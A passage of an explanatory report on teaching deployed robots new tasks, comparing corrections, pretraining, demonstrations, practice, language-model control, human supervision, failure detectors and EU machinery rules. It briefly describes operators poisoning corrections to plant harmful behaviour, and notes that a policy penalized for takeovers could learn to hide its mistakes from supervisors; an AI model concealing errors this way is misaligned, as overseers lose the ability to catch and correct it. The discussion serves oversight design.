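π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data. On new tasks, or familiar ones on a new robot, it succeeds 60% to 80% of the time, which is still too low for most factories. Rho's success rate at inserting plugs from difficult positions was in the same range before corrections. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with such a large dataset, it is hard to tell which tasks are really new.

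The electronics company Xiaomi (2026) dealt with the shortage of robot data by recording most of its data without robots. It pretrained Xiaomi-Robotics-1, released in July 2026, on 100,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects with hand-held grippers in more than 1,700 settings. A vision-language model labelled the recordings. Xiaomi then trained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on data from physical robots, including 7,200 hours it had recorded in homes. Success on physical robots in unfamiliar surroundings rose steadily with the amount of pretraining data and the size of the model, with no sign of levelling off.

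Even so, the model needed demonstrations for complex new tasks. Xiaomi tested it against π0.5 with the same demonstrations:

| New task | Under 10 hours per task: Xiaomi, π0.5 | Under 40 hours per task: Xiaomi, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 70%, 30% | 80%, 40% |
| Refilling a printer | 70%, 20% | 60%, 20% |
| Loading laundry | 80%, 40% | 100%, 50% |
| Packing a box | 80%, 70% | 100%, 100% |
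| Average | 75%, 40% | 85%, 53% |

The hours are averages over the four tasks. The individual results are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten attempts each, so the drop on the printer task may come from a single attempt. The averages are more informative. With less than 10 hours of demonstrations per task, Xiaomi's model did better than π0.5 did with up to four times as many. Better pretraining therefore seems to reduce the work of adaptation considerably, though some is still needed.

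### Recording new demonstrations

Fine-tuning on demonstrations is still the usual way to teach a robot a new task. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the test's designer explains that a person teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times, and a model then trains on the recordings.

The main advantage of demonstrations over corrections is that the robot doesn't have to be able to do any of the task beforehand. Someone correcting a policy that fails at every step ends up doing the whole task. People can also give demonstrations at a separate station, where no half-trained policy is moving the arms and they don't have to react within seconds.

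Robot developers increasingly prepare their models for this step. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from the company RLWRLD and the Korean university KAIST. As with Rho, its developers train it first on many robots, then on one robot, and finally on the target task. If the result isn't good enough, they can add reinforcement learning in the style of RECAP. On tasks with the ALLEX humanoid, RLDX-1 succeeded in 86.8% of attempts, compared with around 40% for π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6. Some of this lead may come from the middle stage, which used the developers' own ALLEX data, and some from the model's design, which includes a memory and inputs for touch and torque.

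Google DeepMind has taken a similar approach with its Gemini Robotics models. In June 2025 it introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device, which runs on the robot, and said developers could adapt it to new tasks with as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations. Faster learning was also one of the aims of Gemini Robotics 2.5, according to InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026). *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind's November announcement, presents the model as the company's most capable VLA, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety.

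FlowDAgger did better on average than fine-tuning in Microsoft's July 2026 robot tests, but the unadapted models already succeeded at each task some of the time. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how well FlowDAgger would work on tasks that are entirely new to the robot.

### Practising alone or as a fleet

Practice takes up the robot's time instead of an operator's, and it can continue overnight.

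Many robots in a fleet can contribute to the same model, which makes rare problems common enough to learn from. Suppose a plug gets stuck in an unusual way once in 1,000 attempts, and each robot makes 200 attempts a day. A single robot encounters the problem about once every five days, while a fleet of 96, as in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, encounters it about 19 times a day. π0.7 shows the benefit of pooling such data, although many of its recordings came from the developer's own tests rather than from customers' robots at work.

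A failed attempt shows what went wrong but not what the robot should have done instead. *RedFlow* (Yan, Li and colleagues, July 2026) proposed finding the answer in the robot's own successes. If one run fails and another succeeds from a similar moment, the successful movement can take the place of a person's correction.

RedFlow starts with a fixed collection of successful and failed runs. A ready-made model estimates from the camera images how much of the task the robot has completed at each moment. RedFlow then groups action chunks for which both this estimate and the position of the robot's joints are similar. Each chunk receives a score:

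$$c_t = p_{t+W} - p_{t-W} + b\,y$$

Here $p$ is the estimated progress, smoothed over time, and $W$ sets how far before and after the chunk to look. The outcome $y$ is 1 if the whole run succeeded and −1 if it failed, and $b$ sets how much the outcome counts. For a chunk with a negative score, the target is a weighted average of the chunks with positive scores in the same group:

$$a^* = \sum_i \alpha_i a_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\kappa}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\kappa}}$$

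A smaller $\kappa$ gives the best chunks more weight. Suppose that in a failed run the robot kept pushing a plug that had caught on the rim. In two successful runs it lifted the plug at a similar moment, by 4 mm in one (score 0.6) and by 6 mm in the other (score 0.2). If $\kappa$ is 0.4, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the target is a lift of about 4.5 mm. Training moves the model's output towards this target and away from the failed push. It also copies high-scoring chunks more strongly than the others.

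On a two-armed robot running π0, average success over three tasks rose from 56.7% to 74.7%, with 100 trials per task. Most of the gain came from folding clothes, where success rose from 36% to 67%. In the LIBERO simulations, RedFlow raised the average from 56.2% to 68.2%, while advantage-weighted regression reached 62.3% using the same runs.

RedFlow also needs far fewer runs than methods that collect new ones throughout training. On one set of LIBERO tasks, it reached 75.8% with 1,536 runs. Three reinforcement learning methods needed between 13,312 and 24,576 new runs to reach the same level.

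The failures contributed only part of this improvement. On three of the four sets of LIBERO tasks, success averaged 72.5% with all the data and 68.0% without the low-quality runs. How the chunks were matched had a larger effect. When Yan and colleagues grouped them by joint position alone, success fell to 43.5%, below the original policy's average of 57.9% on these tasks.

Even with both criteria, the matching ignores the exact position of objects and whether they are touching. RedFlow can therefore treat two moments as similar even if the plug is caught on the left of the rim in one and on the right in the other. Averaging the two successful responses could then give a movement that works in neither case. The researchers describe the target as a local reference that is not guaranteed to be the right action.

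RedFlow also cannot teach the robot a recovery it has never performed. If the robot has never freed a plug from a certain position, the group contains no successful chunk, and training can only discourage the failed one. A person with a 3D mouse can supply the missing movement in a single takeover. The robot can therefore practice on mistakes it sometimes avoids, while people spend their time correcting the ones it never avoids.

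### Explaining the task

An instruction is the fastest way to change what a robot does, if the model understands it. Ai and colleagues used instructions to coach π0.7 through kitchen tasks that its robot data did not include. A person gave it one step at a time, such as "open the air fryer", until it had loaded a sweet potato. Similar coaching worked for toasting a bagel. Earlier models did very badly with the same instructions.

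The researchers also used the coaching to train a second, high-level policy that gives the next instruction at the right moment, so the robot could do the whole task unaided. On five tasks, this worked about as well as live coaching. Nobody had to teleoperate the robot, so someone who knows the task but has never used a 3D mouse could teach it.

Words are less useful when the mistake is in the movement. As Ai and colleagues note, "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle, which is one reason π0.7 can also accept pictures of the desired result. An operator could tell a robot which socket to use much faster than they could show it. But if the plug is tilted by a few degrees, a small twist of a 3D mouse can correct the angle more precisely than a description would.

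Large language models that accept images can also learn from examples, practice and notes in their input, without changes to their weights. This is called in-context learning. An OpenAI employee asked the company's GPT-6 Astra to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm and paintbrushes. Williams (2026) described the results after five iterations as "astonishingly good" in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

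Researchers soon tested the idea more widely. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) lists several systems for GPT-6 Astra, including RoboICL, which combines demonstrations in the prompt with a lasting memory of earlier attempts. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which the model received demonstrations from the training data of 12 benchmarks and up to ten times the usual number of steps. It reports unprecedented performance and concludes that GPT-6 Astra is largely competent at controlling robots but not yet useful in practice. Because the headline results combine the demonstrations with the extra steps, they do not show how much the demonstrations alone contributed.

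Notes on earlier attempts have clear limits when the difficulty is physical. The robotics company Galbot had GPT-6 Astra try five times to walk a simulated humanoid through an obstacle course, giving it written summaries of its earlier attempts (*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, Galbot Team, 2026). On the first try, the robot fell after getting about 1.6 metres closer to the goal. On the next three, it stayed upright but hardly moved forward. For the fifth, the model also received a recording of a walk from another course, and the robot got 2.6 metres closer but was still 6.5 metres away when time ran out. A specialised motion model reached the goal in 13 seconds.

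### Putting a general model in control

A general model can also handle part or all of a robot's control. Its most limited role is planning. For example, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presented a Google model in July 2026 for interpreting video, coordinating tools and getting several robots to work together. Galbot went further and let GPT-6 Astra choose the robot's movements.

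In Galbot's direct mode, the model uses camera images to output target positions for the arms and grippers. In the hybrid mode, π0.5 proposes a chunk of 50 actions, and GPT-6 Astra either approves the first part of the chunk or replaces it with its own short movement. The general model therefore does much the same job as an operator who watches a policy and takes over when necessary.

| Benchmark | π0.5 alone | GPT-6 Astra, direct | GPT-6 Astra with π0.5 |
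|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, ten two-armed tasks | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, ten one-armed tasks | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboCasa365, 15 tasks with a mobile robot | 23% | 33% | 39% |

The RoboDojo figure for π0.5 alone comes from published results, adjusted to the same mix of tasks. The direct mode did best on RoboLab, where most tasks are simple picking and placing, while π0.5 helped more on tasks with two arms, soft objects or difficult contact. GPT-6 Astra supplied only 14% of the movement steps in the hybrid runs on RoboDojo, so a few well-chosen interventions were enough to change many outcomes.

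Anthropic found a similar pattern across language models, which mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

This supervision has drawbacks that learning from corrections is meant to avoid. The weights of both models stayed fixed, so π0.5 itself did not improve and needed supervision again on the next run. GPT-6 Astra also interfered with some things π0.5 could already do. On a task that involved placing a mug at a coffee machine, π0.5 succeeded in three of five attempts alone and in none under supervision.

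The model was also slow and used many tokens, the units of text and image data that a language model processes. In the hybrid mode, 50 RoboDojo attempts used 625 million tokens, or about 12.5 million per attempt. In the walking test, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls averaging 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours. The simulation was paused during each call, but a real humanoid losing its balance could not wait for an answer the way a physical arm holding a plug can.

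General models are improving quickly, however. The robotics company XDOF tests them on physical two-armed robots, giving them 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 41.2% two months later. The newer model was also the first to spread out a T-shirt in this test, after all 143 earlier attempts by various models had failed. An owner who switched to it would gain such abilities without recording any demonstrations or corrections.

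In simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra can control a complete humanoid. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten tasks using a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised every task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, then attempted each task ten times in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts, all the models together put only five dishes in a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

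Language models now hold the top two places in an index of robot benchmarks described in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). On the hardest tasks of a benchmark with physical robots, the best language model completes one in ten, taking about 30 minutes and costing about $115 per completed task. Playground calculates that if the pace of improvement since September continued for a year, the best model would complete nine in ten for about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. The more optimistic projection rests on three months of data, and most of the recent jump came from two models released about a week apart.

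### How the alternatives compare with corrections

The best way to adapt a robot depends on why it fails. If it misunderstands what to do, an instruction may be enough. If it succeeds some of the time, practice can make it more reliable. If it cannot do the task at all, it needs demonstrations or a more capable model. Corrections suit a robot that nearly succeeds but gets into situations it cannot recover from.

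In the table below, an asterisk marks where nobody appears to have measured a method against corrections. The column on what changes has no asterisks because it describes each method's design. The percentages come from Microsoft's July 2026 simulations. The loss of old skills listed for fine-tuning assumes training without replay. Replay would probably prevent most of that loss.

| Method | Human time | What changes in the model | Speed | Risk to old skills | Undoing the change |
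|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections (FlowDAgger) | Constant watching, for 5 to 50 episodes in the tests | A small steering network | Short training runs between attempts or after a batch | Moderate: success on five other tasks fell from 96% to 88% | Switch off the steering network |
| Better pretraining | None for tasks that work at once* | All or nearly all weights, at the developer | Immediate, or a wait for the next model* | Varies with each new version* | Return to the previous model* |
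| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | More: 71% success against 78% from the same number of episodes | All or nearly all weights | Longer training runs* | High: from 96% to 2% | Reload the old checkpoint* |
| Practice | Resetting the scene and judging success* | The model's weights (RedFlow) or a steering network (DSRL) | Slower: DSRL reached 55% after 50 episodes, FlowDAgger 78% | Unclear, depends on the method* | Reload the old checkpoint or switch off the steering network* |
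| Instructions, examples and notes | Talking or writing, sometimes a few demonstrations* | Nothing, or a separate policy that gives instructions | Immediate, or after a few attempts* | Low, if the notes apply to one task only* | Delete the notes or examples* |
| General model in control | Writing an instruction* | Nothing in the robot's own policy | Immediate to set up, but slow in operation* | Some: it can override actions that would have worked* | Give control back to the robot's own policy* |

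## What corrections ask of the people who supervise robots

FlowDAgger needed only 5 to 20 episodes per task in Microsoft's robot tests, but a person had to watch each one and step in when something went wrong. In a factory, one person may supervise several robots at once, and a single correction may change how all of them behave. The results then also depend on how many robots the person supervises and how good that supervision is.

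### Stopping, steering and teaching

An operator with a 3D mouse can stop a learning robot, steer it, and change how it will behave later. One push of the knob can do all three at once, although each task calls for a different kind of person.

Anyone near the robot should be able to stop it. Stopping takes no skill, and an unnecessary stop usually only delays the work. A visitor who sees the arm heading for someone's hand should not have to know the task to stop it.

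Operators need training and a clear view to steer a robot, because a push in the wrong direction can do immediate damage. But they control the robot only until they let go.

A correction used as training data can affect the robot weeks later, along with every other robot that runs the same model. An operator in a hurry may shove a jammed plug free, which is acceptable once but would be a bad habit for the robot to learn. Whoever decides what the model trains on needs time to review the recordings and test the result, which an operator with a stuck robot doesn't have.

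*RoboCopilot* describes a system in which the same person steers the robot and teaches it. When the operator takes hold of the leader arm, control passes from the policy to the operator, and a computer adds the operator's movements to the data on which the policy keeps training. Buttons on the device let the operator choose which data to save.

Training after the teaching session instead of during it need not reduce performance. The system's developers compared a policy fine-tuned throughout the session with one trained from scratch afterwards on the same data. With 20 recorded runs of an industrial transport task, the fine-tuned policy completed the task 75% of the time and the one trained afterwards 91.7%. The results for this task are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests about a dozen attempts each, so the gap may be only two attempts. Still, training afterwards was no worse, and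 it gives someone a chance to remove bad corrections first.

### Noticing a mistake in time

People are bad at watching machines that rarely fail. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch for rare double jumps of a clock hand, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation also leaves people with the hardest cases while depriving them of the practice they need to handle those cases.

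People who supervise several robots must also divide their attention among them. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), ten people supervised three simulated arms that each had to thread a ring over a peg. With HG-DAgger, the participants watched all three arms and decided when to take over. With the other methods, the robots asked for help, and the participants played a card-matching game between requests.

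| Method | Who starts a takeover | Tasks completed | Takeovers | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 5.1 | 10.6 | – |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than when people watched them constantly, even though the participants were also playing a game. But badly timed requests for help are worse than none. With SafeDAgger, the robots interrupted people most often and completed the fewest tasks. Participants also reported more frustration and mental load with SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger than with the other two methods. The sessions show how hard it is to watch three robots, but they were too short to show how attention fades over a shift.

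Even an attentive person needs time to react. The operator in the Sirius study took about two seconds to notice a problem. In that time, a gripper moving at 10 cm per second travels 20 cm. Human supervision therefore cannot replace automatic limits on speed, force and workspace. It is better suited to catching mistakes that develop slowly, such as a plug sitting at an angle.

The best moment to help may pass before anything looks wrong. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of simulated robots at many points during each attempt, then restarted the robots from those points and counted how often they still succeeded. They examined 66 failures of OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available VLA. Only 14 had any saved point from which the policy had roughly an even chance of succeeding by itself. The last such point came at a median of step 44 out of 220. When the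 robot later dropped an object, it did so a median of 34 steps after that point.

A simple scripted response increased the number of recoverable failures from 14 to 34. The arm paused, sometimes released the object, and moved back before the policy resumed. A skilled person can do much more than this script, so they probably have more time to act than these figures suggest. But an operator who waits for the object to fall will often have a harder job than one who steps in when the robot grasps it badly.

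### Robots that ask for help

ThriftyDAgger asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or risky. It measures unfamiliarity much as HG-DAgger's developers measured uncertainty, by how strongly several policies disagree. But a familiar situation can also be dangerous, for example when the ring is wedged against the side of the peg. A further network, $Q$, therefore estimates the chance of completing the task, with a discount for delay, and the robot asks for help if

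$$1 - Q(s,a) > \beta$$

The user can set a budget, such as 1% of time steps, instead of choosing $\beta$ directly. The software then sets one threshold that only the most unfamiliar 1% of earlier situations exceed and another that only the riskiest 1% exceed. Because either threshold can trigger a takeover, the total can be higher than the budget. In the simulated peg task, unfamiliarity triggered a takeover in 1.15% of steps and risk in another 0.79%.

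After training on that task, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. Some of the improvement may come from more human data. The ThriftyDAgger robot kept the person in control until it estimated a high chance of success, so people supplied about 44 actions per successful training episode, compared with 20 under HG-DAgger. With a person available to help, both methods succeeded in all 20 attempts.

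A robot can also ask for approval before it moves. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm inserted bolts into a 3D-printed engine. When it was uncertain, it showed the operator which bolt it planned to pick up and where it would put it. Approving a plan took 3.7 seconds on average and correcting one took 7.0. This works for decisions that a person can check quickly, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not suit control that needs feedback many times per second.

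The user of this system specifies what share of the robot's mistakes the questions should catch. The difficulty is that nobody checks the plans the robot does not ask about, so a robot that asks only when it is uncertain never discovers its confident mistakes. ASkDAgger therefore also asks at random. If the uncertainty threshold catches a share $c$ of the mistakes and the robot asks about a random share $p$ of its other plans, the total share it catches is

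$$c + p\,(1-c)$$

If the robot asks about a random 20% of plans, the threshold has to catch 87.5% of mistakes to reach a total of 90%. Software uses the checked plans to estimate the outcomes of the unchecked ones. In a test on handwritten digits with a 90% target, the full method caught 89.9% of mistakes. Without estimates for unchecked cases, it caught only 62.8%, because most of the answers it had came from cases where it was already uncertain.

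### Failure detectors for VLAs

Researchers have also built detectors that raise an alarm when a VLA seems to be failing. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure. It combines two signs of trouble, internal features that are unusual compared with normal data and successive action chunks that contradict each other. For example, the first chunk might have the gripper moving left over the next half-second while the second has it moving right. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) instead trains a small detector on the VLA's internal activations. Both methods have to balance early alarms against false ones, since a more sensitive detector usually produces more of each.

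Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested several detectors in simulation. One of the simplest raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for some time. They set it to give false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, then tested it on new attempts.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that failed | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures the detector missed | 12% | 48% |
| False alarms in successful attempts | 7.3% | 7.0% |
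| Average time of the alarm in failed attempts | Step 133 of 220 | Step 129 of 220 |
| Highest false-alarm rate at which stopping pays off | 1.0% | 0.45% |

A more elaborate detector, which uses OpenVLA-OFT's internal features, also had a target of 5% but gave false alarms in 26.5% of successful attempts. A threshold that works on one set of attempts may therefore fail on the next.

The last row of the table assumes that every alarm stops the robot and resets the scene. In simplified form, the break-even rate is

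$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{F}$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that fail, $d$ is the share of failures the detector catches, $S$ is what an early stop saves and $F$ is what a false alarm costs. For OpenVLA-OFT, stopping a failed attempt early saves only 0.09 times the cost of a reset, because the attempt would otherwise just run out of time. A false alarm costs 1.24 resets, since the robot has to start again on a task it would have completed. The break-even rate is therefore about 1%.

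This result depends heavily on how much harm a failure does. In the simulations, all failures were timeouts, and nothing broke. If a timely alarm also prevented damage equivalent to one reset, the same calculation would give a break-even rate of about 11%, and the detector would be worth using. Responding to alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a reset also helped, reducing the extra burden of acting on them by a factor of between 3 and 13, although no detector clearly beat leaving the two main policies alone.

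False alarms become a bigger problem as robots improve. In 1,000 attempts by OpenVLA-OFT, the simple detector would raise about 121 correct alarms and 63 false ones. If the policy failed only 1% of the time and the detector stayed the same, it would raise about 9 correct alarms and 72 false ones. A supervisor who finds nothing wrong eight times out of nine may well start to dismiss alarms without looking.

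### How many robots one person can help

Suppose each robot needs 30 seconds of help every 10 minutes. Ten robots then need five minutes of help in every ten, so one person is busy half the time. Twenty robots would keep that person busy all the time, but only if each one needed help just as the person finished with another.

In practice, some calls overlap. The table shows what happens, according to standard queueing theory, if each robot works for an average of 9.5 minutes between calls, the calls come at random, and their length varies around an average of 30 seconds.

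| Robots and people | Time each person is busy | Calls that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 robots, 1 person | 48% | 44% | 21 s |
| 20 robots, 1 person | 87% | 84% | 93 s |
| 20 robots, 2 people | 49% | 29% | 7 s |

When one person supervises 20 robots, a robot that needs half a minute of help waits about a minute and a half for it. The person still has some free time, because robots waiting for help don't make new calls. Adding a second person cuts the wait to seven seconds if the two share all 20 robots. Sharing the robots is much better than assigning ten to each person, because either person can answer any call.

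When several robots need help at once, someone has to decide which comes first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives each robot a priority score. Its best-known rule first helps robots that have stopped completely, then those in unfamiliar situations, then those at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, it leaves stopped robots idle because resetting them teaches the policy nothing. *Fleet-DAgger* tested this approach with 100 simulated robots, and with four physical arms and two remote operators. In these experiments, the robots achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as they did under the alternatives. This is a measure of productivity, so a company would need a separate rule for robots that could hurt someone while they wait.

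The table also assumes that robots get into trouble independently. Robots with the same policy often get into trouble together, because a new type of plug, for example, can cause trouble for all of them on the same morning. If ten robots request help at once, the last one waits four and a half minutes. Each robot therefore needs a safe way to pause, such as putting down what it is holding.

Very reliable robots give their supervisors too little practice. If each robot needs 30 seconds of help per eight-hour shift, a person supervising ten of them gets only five minutes of practice per shift. Keeping that person busy half the time would take 480 robots, and a fault that stopped all of them would take four hours to clear at 30 seconds each. It may be better to have a few people share a large fleet and practise regularly on recorded or simulated failures, with extra staff on call for faults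 that affect many robots.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Waymo's robotaxi service already works roughly this way. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The agents do not watch the cars continuously. A car sends a question when it needs information, and its driving software can use or reject the answer.

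That is about 43 cars per agent. If all the cars were on the road and the agents did nothing else, each car could get 14 seconds of attention every ten minutes, less than half of what each robot gets in the staffing example. The actual demand is unknown. Senator Edward Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

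The companies also give remote staff different powers. Tesla told the senator that its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo said it does not use remote driving, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some of its US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, but had done so only in training.

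An incident in Austin, Texas, shows that asking for help can make matters worse. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car without passengers stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus that was picking up children. The car asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended, though nobody was hurt.

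The car had been right to stop, and an agent's mistaken answer set it moving again. Waymo's software could have rejected the answer but did not. The agent was in Michigan, so the delay on an overseas connection cannot explain the error. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend a total of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit, which matters little for a stationary car. A robot arm moving at 10 cm per second would travel 3 to 5 cm in that time, before a remote operator's correction could reach it.

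### When people teach badly

The Austin mistake affected one car on one morning. If a company trained its model on such answers, the same "No" could lead every car using that model to treat a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms as safe to pass. The NTSB did not report whether Waymo trains its model on agents' answers.

Some robot companies train their models on corrections from remote operators. New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry* describes Isaac 0, a home laundry-folding robot sold by Weave Robotics that takes 30 to 90 minutes per load and sometimes needs a remote operator. According to the investor-research site Sacra, a specialist who sees through the robot's cameras takes over for five to ten seconds at a time, and the corrections feed back into Weave's model. A specialist's way of handling a sleeve in one home can then spread to the robots in all the others.

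Even good operators can cause problems if they correct the robot differently. Suppose one frees a stuck plug by tilting it left and the other by tilting it right, and inverting these movements gives noise inputs of −1 and 1. FlowDAgger's steering network then learns to output the average, 0, and the resulting movement may not free the plug. Research on supervising fleets offers little guidance on this. Fleet-DAgger assumes that all supervisors act alike, and Luijkx and colleagues left imperfect teachers to future work.

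An operator's habits can also spread to the robot because training gives corrections extra weight. In FlowDAgger, corrections make up half of every training batch. If five operators work equal hours but one intervenes twice as often as each of the others, that person supplies a third of the corrections and a sixth of the training examples. If this operator presses plugs in too hard, perhaps because a 3D mouse gives no sense of force, the robot may learn to do so too.

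Someone with access to the controls or a stolen account could also deliberately teach a robot badly, by supplying corrections that look normal but lead to harmful behaviour in particular situations. A routine test would miss this if it did not include those situations. None of the correction methods described so far has been tested against such an attack, and several treat every human correction as a good example.

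Companies can reduce these risks with ordinary security measures. They can require operators to sign in, record who made each correction and limit how much of the training data comes from one person. A second person can review unusual corrections before training. If the company keeps the original data, it can also retrain the model without one operator's corrections. For FlowDAgger, this means retraining only the small steering network.

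### What a falling takeover rate means

Takeovers can become rarer because the robot has improved or because the supervisor misses more mistakes. The following example leaves out unnecessary takeovers.

| Per 100 attempts | At first | Better robot | Less attentive supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a mistake | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Share of mistakes noticed | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Takeovers | 18 | 9 | 9 |
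| Mistakes nobody noticed | 2 | 1 | 11 |

Takeovers halve in both cases, but unnoticed mistakes rise from 2 to 11 with the less attentive supervisor. A policy penalized for takeovers could have the same effect by learning to hide its mistakes.

A second person can tell whether the robot has improved or the supervisor has become less attentive by reviewing 50 randomly chosen recordings of attempts without a takeover. The reviewer can expect to find about six mistakes if the supervisor has become less attentive, but usually none or one if the robot has improved. The reviewer should not know what the supervisor thought of the attempts.

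Measurements that do not depend on the supervisor also help. Physical Intelligence reports that adding Weave's data to a model's pretraining reduced interventions per load of laundry by 50% and reduced how often the robot missed its grasp at least twice in a row by 42%. An inattentive operator could explain the drop in interventions but not the drop in missed grasps, so the robot very probably did improve. In a factory, the equivalent might be the number of damaged sockets found at final inspection.

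A company can measure the policy directly by having the robot attempt tasks from fixed starting positions without human help, provided that someone other than its supervisor judges the results. To measure a remote supervisor's attention, the company can insert recordings of known failures into the video feed and count how many the supervisor catches, as long as the supervisor's controls are disconnected from the real robot during the test.

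If a robot decides when to ask for help, its developers also have to check whether its threshold for asking has changed. A robot that asks half as often may have become more capable or only more confident. Developers can use ASkDAgger's random questions to tell which, because some are about plans the robot would otherwise have carried out without asking.

A company that rewards supervisors for low takeover rates gives them a reason to let a robot continue when they doubt it will succeed. It would do better to judge them by the mistakes they miss and the quality of their corrections, both of which a reviewer can assess from recordings.

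## Safety rules for robots that change after deployment

A robot cell consists of a robot, its tools, and the fences, sensors and stop buttons around it. In the European Union, whoever builds a cell must assess its hazards before anyone uses it, and the assessment covers the cell as it is then. If the robot later learns from its operators, its movements change while the fence around it stays the same. Safety law therefore has to specify which later changes the first assessment still covers.

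### The Machinery Regulation

As of December 2026, Directive 2006/42/EC governs machinery safety in the European Union, and it has no specific provisions on machines that learn. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027. The regulation exempts machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories, so it matters more to a factory that uses Rho than to Microsoft's own experiments.

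The Regulation is strictest about learning in safety functions, which reduce risk, for example by stopping the arms when a sensor detects a person. If a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" uses machine learning to perform such a function, an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, must take part in the assessment. The manufacturer of an ordinary robot cell can do the whole assessment itself. The notified bodies have begun to coordinate their approach, and the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) lists a sheet on these self-evolving systems.

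The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A robot that changes its own weights as it works clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a robot qualifies if it runs a fixed checkpoint until an engineer loads the next one. A cautious manufacturer would count such a robot as partially self-evolving, because what happens to it at work determines how it behaves later.

Three requirements apply specifically to the control systems of self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy. The first requires the machine to stay within its "defined task and movement space". A conventional controller can enforce the movement space, whatever the policy outputs. The task is harder to limit, because a VLA attempts whatever someone asks of it in ordinary language. A factory could accept only instructions from a fixed list, but it would lose some of the flexibility it paid for.

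It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Correcting in this sense is different from teaching, although an operator who pushes a 3D mouse may be doing both. A robot that can learn from its mistakes but cannot be stopped or restored to its earlier behaviour would hardly meet this requirement.

The third requirement is to record how software-based safety systems reach their decisions. It is one of several duties to keep records:

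| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines | One year after collection |
| Log of interventions and of uploaded versions of safety software | Five years after the upload |
| Technical documentation | Ten years after the machine goes on sale or into service |
| Evidence of any change to installed software or its configuration | None stated |

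"Intervention" here appears to mean access to the machine's software or hardware, not an operator taking control of the robot. The Regulation does not require a factory to store every correction made with a 3D mouse, although those recordings may best explain why the robot changed.

Under another rule, which applies to all machines, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. A robot may therefore learn a better way to hold a plug, but it may not learn to work faster by ignoring a speed limit that protects people.

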